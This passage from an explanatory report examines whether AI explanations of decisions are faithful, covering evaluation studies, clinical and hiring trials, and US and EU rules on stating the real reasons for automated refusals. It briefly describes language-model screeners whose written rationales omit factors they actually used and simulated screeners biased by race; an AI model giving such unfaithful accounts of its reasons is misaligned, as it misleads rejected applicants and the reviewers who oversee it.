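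MaRC selects passages by optimising nearly the same properties that the tests measure, so its high scores partly reflect its design. When the researchers removed the selected words and retrained the classifier, a ranking based on simple attention weights did better than either method. ISR must pick short, unbroken runs of words, so some of its explanations will inevitably contain incomplete sentences. The expert's verdict is good evidence that a lawyer could not use these explanations, but it doesn't settle whether they were faithful.

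Expert reviews like this are expensive, and Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the expert. The best of three models, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient with a kappa of 0.40. The test used only 30 sets of passages, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, had a kappa of −0.03 when given no examples of the expert's judgements.

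### Do human graders explain their own grades faithfully?

All these comparisons use people's reasons as the benchmark, but people can also misreport why they made a decision. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how evaluators often cannot accurately report what influenced them. For example, a teacher may form an overall impression of an essay and only then look for passages that justify the mark.

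Talsania and colleagues examined 400 sets of marks that ten tutors had given to school essays. For each essay, a tutor scored ten criteria, such as plot and characters, wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria. The researchers built a formula to reconstruct the total mark from these parts, then removed parts to see how much the result changed. Removing a criterion could change it a lot, while removing highlighted passages had little effect. The researchers suggest that tutors may highlight passages mainly to justify a mark they have already decided on.

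The formula itself produces this result. For each criterion with *n* highlighted passages, it calculates

*p* = (1/*n*) Σ (marks awarded / marks available)

The fraction is the same for every passage because the tutor gives one mark for the whole criterion. For example, one tutor gave an essay a third of the available marks for its characters and highlighted four passages. The average across the four passages is a third, and it stays a third if three of them are removed. Only removing all four changes *p*, to 0. The calculation would give the same answer whether the tutor had weighed each passage carefully or picked them at random.

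A second check has a similar fault. The researchers classed criteria as important or unimportant by how much the reconstruction fell without them, then confirmed that removing the important ones made it fall further than removing the unimportant ones, which was bound to happen. They do acknowledge that their tests concern the structure of explanations and not the causes of grades.

Their data are more informative about how much graders differ. Differences between tutors accounted for 6.8% of the variation in scores, after allowing for differences between essays. Tutors also fell into two groups, one of which highlighted many more passages about accuracy and language. A model's reasons may therefore match one tutor's but not another's, and an "expert agreement" score from a single rater depends partly on which rater the researchers hired.

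To test whether a tutor's reasons are faithful, researchers would need to change something in the essay, such as the handwriting or the student's name, and check whether the mark changes and whether the tutor mentions that feature. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on fictitious résumés and measured how employers responded, but they did not collect the employers' reasons. Until such tests are common, a match between a model's reasons and an expert's does not show that the model's are accurate, because the expert's may be inaccurate too.

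### Whether explanations improve decisions

A trial can avoid the question of who has the right reasons by measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation. It has to compare three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

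*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat maps. Only the first increase was statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the second increase amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The surgeons always saw the heat maps last, so this increase could also reflect another look at the same scan.

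The lung cancer study that scored Grad-CAM maps on the pointing game reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read the 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, cutting errors from about 30 per reader to about one, and their reading time fell by roughly a quarter. Practice and memory could explain part of the improvement, especially in speed, because the heat maps always came on the second reading and no group read the images twice without them.

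Another problem is that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a trial, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, even an explanation unrelated to how the AI reached its advice.

The same effect can occur when some of the advice is wrong. Suppose the payroll screener recommends passing or rejecting each applicant, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *f*₁ the share of correct ones that the recruiter follows and *f*₀ the share of wrong ones that the recruiter follows. The recruiter's accuracy is then

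*a f*₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*₀)

A useful explanation would raise *f*₁ or lower *f*₀. A merely persuasive one raises both. With 1,000 applicants and a screener that is right about 900 of them, the results might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 810 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
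| Correct final decisions | 860 | 875 |

Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, so the explanations would look like a success in a trial that measured only accuracy. But the recruiter now corrects 20 of the screener's mistakes instead of 50. If most of those mistakes affect applicants with gaps in employment, that group is worse off, and the average doesn't show it. Trials therefore need to include wrong recommendations and report the results for them separately.

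### Trust without better judgement

Many studies measure how much people say they trust or understand an explanation instead of testing their decisions. In one survey described in the 2026 review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and understandability. Another study randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The review describes this as the most rigorous evaluation it found, but the participants were not medical experts.

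Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. When the screener is often wrong about a group of applicants, a good explanation should make a recruiter trust it less. A questionnaire that counts high trust as success would give that explanation a low score. In Hong and Roth's small study of human observers, explanations raised confidence far more than accuracy.

There is less evidence on written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, notes that earlier research mostly tested whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence physicians. Ito and colleagues compared reports with heat maps, but they collected ratings and did not measure whether either helped doctors diagnose patients more accurately.

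### Can a reviewer detect an unfaithful explanation?

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch an automated screener's mistakes, but reviewers may defer to the screener. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated language models that favoured candidates of some races over others. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

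Suppose a screener recommends 40% of one group and 30% of an equally qualified group. If a recruiter follows 90% of its recommendations and selects candidates from both groups at the same rate in the remaining cases, the gap shrinks only from ten percentage points to nine. The recruiter's review removes very little of the bias, even though a person has approved every decision.

An explanation could help by giving the recruiter something to check. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, argue that quotations are better for this than free text. In their example, a model wrongly removes an online comment as a personal attack. Its written reason, that the comment contains an insult, sounds sufficient. But the quotation shows that the writer was using a swear word to praise a barbecue restaurant, so a moderator would see the mistake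 immediately.

One study tested whether models give worse evidence when their decisions are wrong, using GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on five datasets in which people had marked the relevant passages. When GPT-4 checked scientific claims, its quotations had an F1 score of 0.76 against the human-marked passages if its answer was correct and 0.11 if it was wrong. On health questions, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, too close for poor evidence to be much help in spotting wrong answers. Some of the gap on scientific claims may come from cases where the correct answer was that the text contained no relevant evidence, since any quotation would then count as wrong.

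Good evidence can also accompany a wrong answer. On a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4 got 41 questions wrong while quoting evidence. For 17 of them, it had found most of the passages that people had marked, and it still answered wrongly when the researchers gave it those passages. A reviewer who checked only that the quotations were relevant would have accepted these answers. The study did not include human reviewers, so it measures how much reviewers could learn from the quotations but not how much they would notice.

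Elbakian and Carton also distinguish whether the evidence is correct from whether the model used it. A recruiter can check the résumé to see if the evidence is correct, but that does not show whether the model used it.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment on how clinicians react to false explanations. Clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with a dose recommended by an AI, and finally with an explanation as well. Unknown to the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled the explanation so that each feature of the patient's case appeared with another feature's contribution.

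This design can reveal whether clinicians follow an explanation blindly, but it makes false explanations easier to spot than usual. Experts checked the shuffled explanations to make sure none described a plausible clinical situation, so a clinician could reject them using medical knowledge alone. The study also combined the accuracy of the dose and the clinician's confidence in a single benefit score, which makes it harder to tell whether an explanation improved the dose or only made the clinician more certain.

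A harder test would replace the real reasons with false but medically sensible ones, or leave out a factor that had changed the dose. Medical knowledge would not help then, because the explanation would be a good reason for the dose but not the model's reason.

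## What the law requires and what each kind of record can prove

Giving a rejected applicant a false explanation can be illegal, even if it sounds sensible and might satisfy a doctor or a recruiter. US credit law and EU data-protection law both require the actual reasons for an automated refusal. Neither specifies how to find those reasons, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on which records the lender or employer kept.

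### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender has 30 days to send a notice that either includes the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them.

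In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The standard for understandability is lower. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must disclose the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. For example, a lender whose model penalised applicants for not mentioning floor-buffing would have to tell them so. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four are unlikely to help.

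The bureau also issued two circulars on complex models. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those reasons were inaccurate or too vague. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

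They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal may not be final. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), adds that the bureau did not question the documents' analysis or conclusions. Lenders may now face less pressure from the bureau, but the regulation still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models. The instructions for the sample forms also contain the second circular's main point. In the Federal Reserve's parallel version, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender does not satisfy the duty by ticking a reason on the form if it did not use that factor.

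Regulation B leaves the choice of method to the lender. For scoring systems, the official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who barely passed. If the scorecard is additive, these differences are SHAP values with independent fill-in, calculated against two background groups. Attributions therefore fit the regulation easily, although it does not require them.

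The two methods can give different main reasons for the same rejection. Suppose a loan applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for repayment history. Compared with the average applicant, who gets 30 and 18, they fall further short on income (10 points) than on repayment history (8). Compared with the average applicant who only just passed, who gets 32 and 26, they fall further short on repayment history (16 points) than on income (12). Both answers are accurate, so a lender should choose its method before it starts rejecting people.

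An attribution can still break the accuracy rule, because SHAP with conditional fill-in could list a factor the model never scored, as it did with the postcode in the skills-test example. A joint rationale can break the rule too, so a lender that copies one into its notice needs separate evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

None of this applies to the payroll applicant in the United States, because the Act covers only credit. In 2024 the bureau issued a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, but it withdrew it on the same day it withdrew the others.

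### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a company makes solely by automated means, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention as examples. The payroll screener rejects everyone below 70 without involving a recruiter, so an applicant in the EU could use this right.

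In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

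The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be true and understandable. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which computed the score, although a different company had refused the contract. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal.

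The explanation must also make clear which personal data the system used. A joint rationale may fail to do this, because a language model processes the whole application, while the payroll paragraph mentions only a few items. If the employment gap lowered the score, an explanation that omitted it would not describe the principles actually applied.

For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Neither the payroll paragraph nor the bar chart does this. The chart's three negative contributions total 27 points. Even if the screener simply added up points, an applicant with average points for all three items would score 67 and still fail. If the features interact, that calculation is unreliable. The employer could give a better answer by rescoring the application with three years of experience and a certificate.

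The Austrian court also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation. Its expert had proposed that she receive her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Austrian court feared that without a check like this, companies could give false information.

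The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. But it ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An employer may therefore need a file that a court can check, even if the applicant never sees all of it.

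### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, so an employer might avoid it by having a recruiter make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was meant to cover such cases too. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The payroll applicant's explanation should include the employer's choice of 70 as the cut-off. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

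Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear", so people must be able to understand them. It does not use the phrase "actually applied", but a court would probably also require the reasons to be true, since the CJEU interpreted "meaningful" that way in the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which a false explanation would not do. Article 86 favours neither joint rationales nor attributions.

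It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change or expressly postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties attached to them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

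The Omnibus also amended an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption is from the whole Act, including Article 86, so read literally, the Article 86 right covers no privately used hiring screener now in service. An applicant could argue that lawmakers listed the parts they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. The literal reading seems stronger, and until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

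The exemption could last well beyond 2027. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system marketed before the new date could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For a private employer, the exemption may depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside a screener counts as a significant change in design.

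The postponed duties include automatic logging, which would supply part of a decision file. The EU's AI Office can order operators under its supervision to keep data and documents, but mainly when one company developed both the model and the system built on it. An employer that buys its screener from a vendor would usually fall outside that power.

### The two explanations as evidence

The screener writes a joint rationale together with the grade. If the employer stores the complete output, with its date and the model version, the record proves what the screener wrote about the applicant, so the employer can't later replace a stated reason, such as short experience, with one that is easier to defend. But the record doesn't prove that the screener gave a 40 because of the short experience.

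Generating the reasons again is a poor way to check them, because each run can produce different ones. Suppose that in 100 new runs, 70 paragraphs cite short experience and 30 cite weak spreadsheet skills. The stored paragraph is still the one the applicant's run produced, but the variation weakens any claim that the paragraph gives the one true reason for the score. Storing the random seed makes the paragraph easier to reproduce, but the copy may not be exact, because small rounding differences between computers can change one token and then everything after it.

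A better check reuses the stored text. For a reason-first rationale, a tester gives the same model the application and the original paragraph, then computes *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), the probability of each score. Nothing is sampled at random, so the result should match the original probabilities apart from rounding. The tester can then edit the paragraph, or remove the gap from the application, and measure how the probabilities change. For a grade-first rationale, the tester computes *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each score given the application alone.

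The employer can compute a SHAP chart years after the decision, but only with the same model version, background data, fill-in rule and software settings. Changing the background data alone moved the contribution of the failed skills test from −20 to −40. Approximate SHAP also needs the same random seed and number of samples. If the screener's scores vary from run to run, two computations will probably agree only within a margin.

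Because an employer can compute the chart later, the chart is also easier to manipulate. After a complaint, the employer could try several background groups and submit the chart with the smallest bar for the gap. The chart is stronger evidence if the employer fixed the settings in writing before the decision or produced the chart on the day of the decision.

When a vendor retires a model that an employer used through an online service, the employer keeps the written rationale but can no longer test whether it affected the grade, recompute the explanation or rescore the application. A rerun on the vendor's new model would be weak evidence about the old one, particularly if the new model no longer penalises employment gaps. The employer could require the vendor by contract to keep the old model available for as long as applicants can bring a claim. Otherwise, it would have to run the tests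 at the time of the decision and store the results.

### What the payroll file must contain

The table lists the records someone else would need in order to check the paragraph, recompute the chart or rerun the application with one detail changed.

| Record | Paragraph | Chart | Paired rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application as the screener received it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job posting, full prompt and scoring instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
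| Exact model version, still in working order | To test its effect on the grade | Yes | Yes |
| Complete original output, with its date | Yes | Score only | For comparison |
| Sampling settings | To generate new paragraphs | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for turning the application into features | If the screener uses one | Yes | If the screener uses one |
| Background applications and fill-in rule | No | Yes | No |
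| SHAP software version, sample size and seed | No | Yes | No |
| Cut-off of 70 | To explain the rejection | To explain the rejection | To count passes |

The text the screener receives may differ from the document the applicant sent. If the software that extracted text from a PDF dropped the line about a payroll certificate, the statement that the applicant lists no certification would match the screener's input but not the original document. The employer needs both versions to find the error.

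The background group is the hardest item to keep, because it consists of other people's applications. The GDPR limits how long an employer can store personal data, so the employer may have to remove identifying details or use a smaller group. If the remaining data are still confidential, a court can examine them under the CJEU's ruling without passing them to the applicant.

Existing record-keeping rules cover only part of this list. Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months in most consumer cases. It does not mention SHAP settings or a working copy of the model.

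With a complete file, the parties could settle many of the claims that might come up in the payroll dispute:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The screener wrote these reasons with the score | Stored output |
| The applicant has fourteen months of payroll experience | Application, and if necessary the applicant's employment records |
| The job required three years | Job posting |
| The paragraph affected the score | Rescoring with a different paragraph, for a reason-first screener only |
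| Experience contributed −13 relative to past applicants | SHAP recomputed with the original settings |
| The gap lowered the score | Paired rerun |
| The gap had no effect | Paired rerun, which can only put a limit on the effect |
| The applicant would have passed without the gap | Paired rerun, counting passes |

### Rerunning the application without the gap

Neither explanation can prove that an unlisted factor had no effect. The written rationale can leave out something the model used, and the chart computed afterwards has no bar for the tone of the cover letter because tone was not one of the features.

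The paired rerun needs a second version of the application with something in place of the gap. If the applicant's payroll job lasts 18 months longer, relevant experience rises from 14 months to 32, and the rerun measures the combined effect of removing the gap and adding experience. Extending an earlier job outside payroll would be better, because relevant experience would stay at 14 months. A third version could keep the gap but explain it as parental leave, to test whether the reason for the gap matters.

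Suppose the tester runs the original version and the version without the gap 100 times each, and gets average scores of 41 and 47. If the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(8²/100 + 8²/100) ≈ 1.1

The estimated penalty is therefore six points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8 to 8.2. With only one run of each version, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a six-point difference would be little evidence of a penalty.

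Suppose also that none of the 200 runs reaches 70. The employer could reasonably claim that the gap was not why the applicant missed out on an interview, since the application would almost certainly have failed without it. But the employer could not claim that the gap had no effect on the score. In the EU, the applicant could argue that the explanation should have mentioned the gap because the screener used it. If this were a US loan application, the lender would have to decide whether a six-point penalty was one of the principal reasons for the refusal.

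If the difference were 0.4 points instead, the interval would run from about −1.8 to 2.6. That would rule out a six-point penalty but not a penalty of one or two points, which could matter to an applicant who scored 69. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 2,000 runs of each version.

The result would apply only to this application and this way of filling the gap. If the applicant also suspects that a name or postcode affected the score, the tester has to run the old model again for each.
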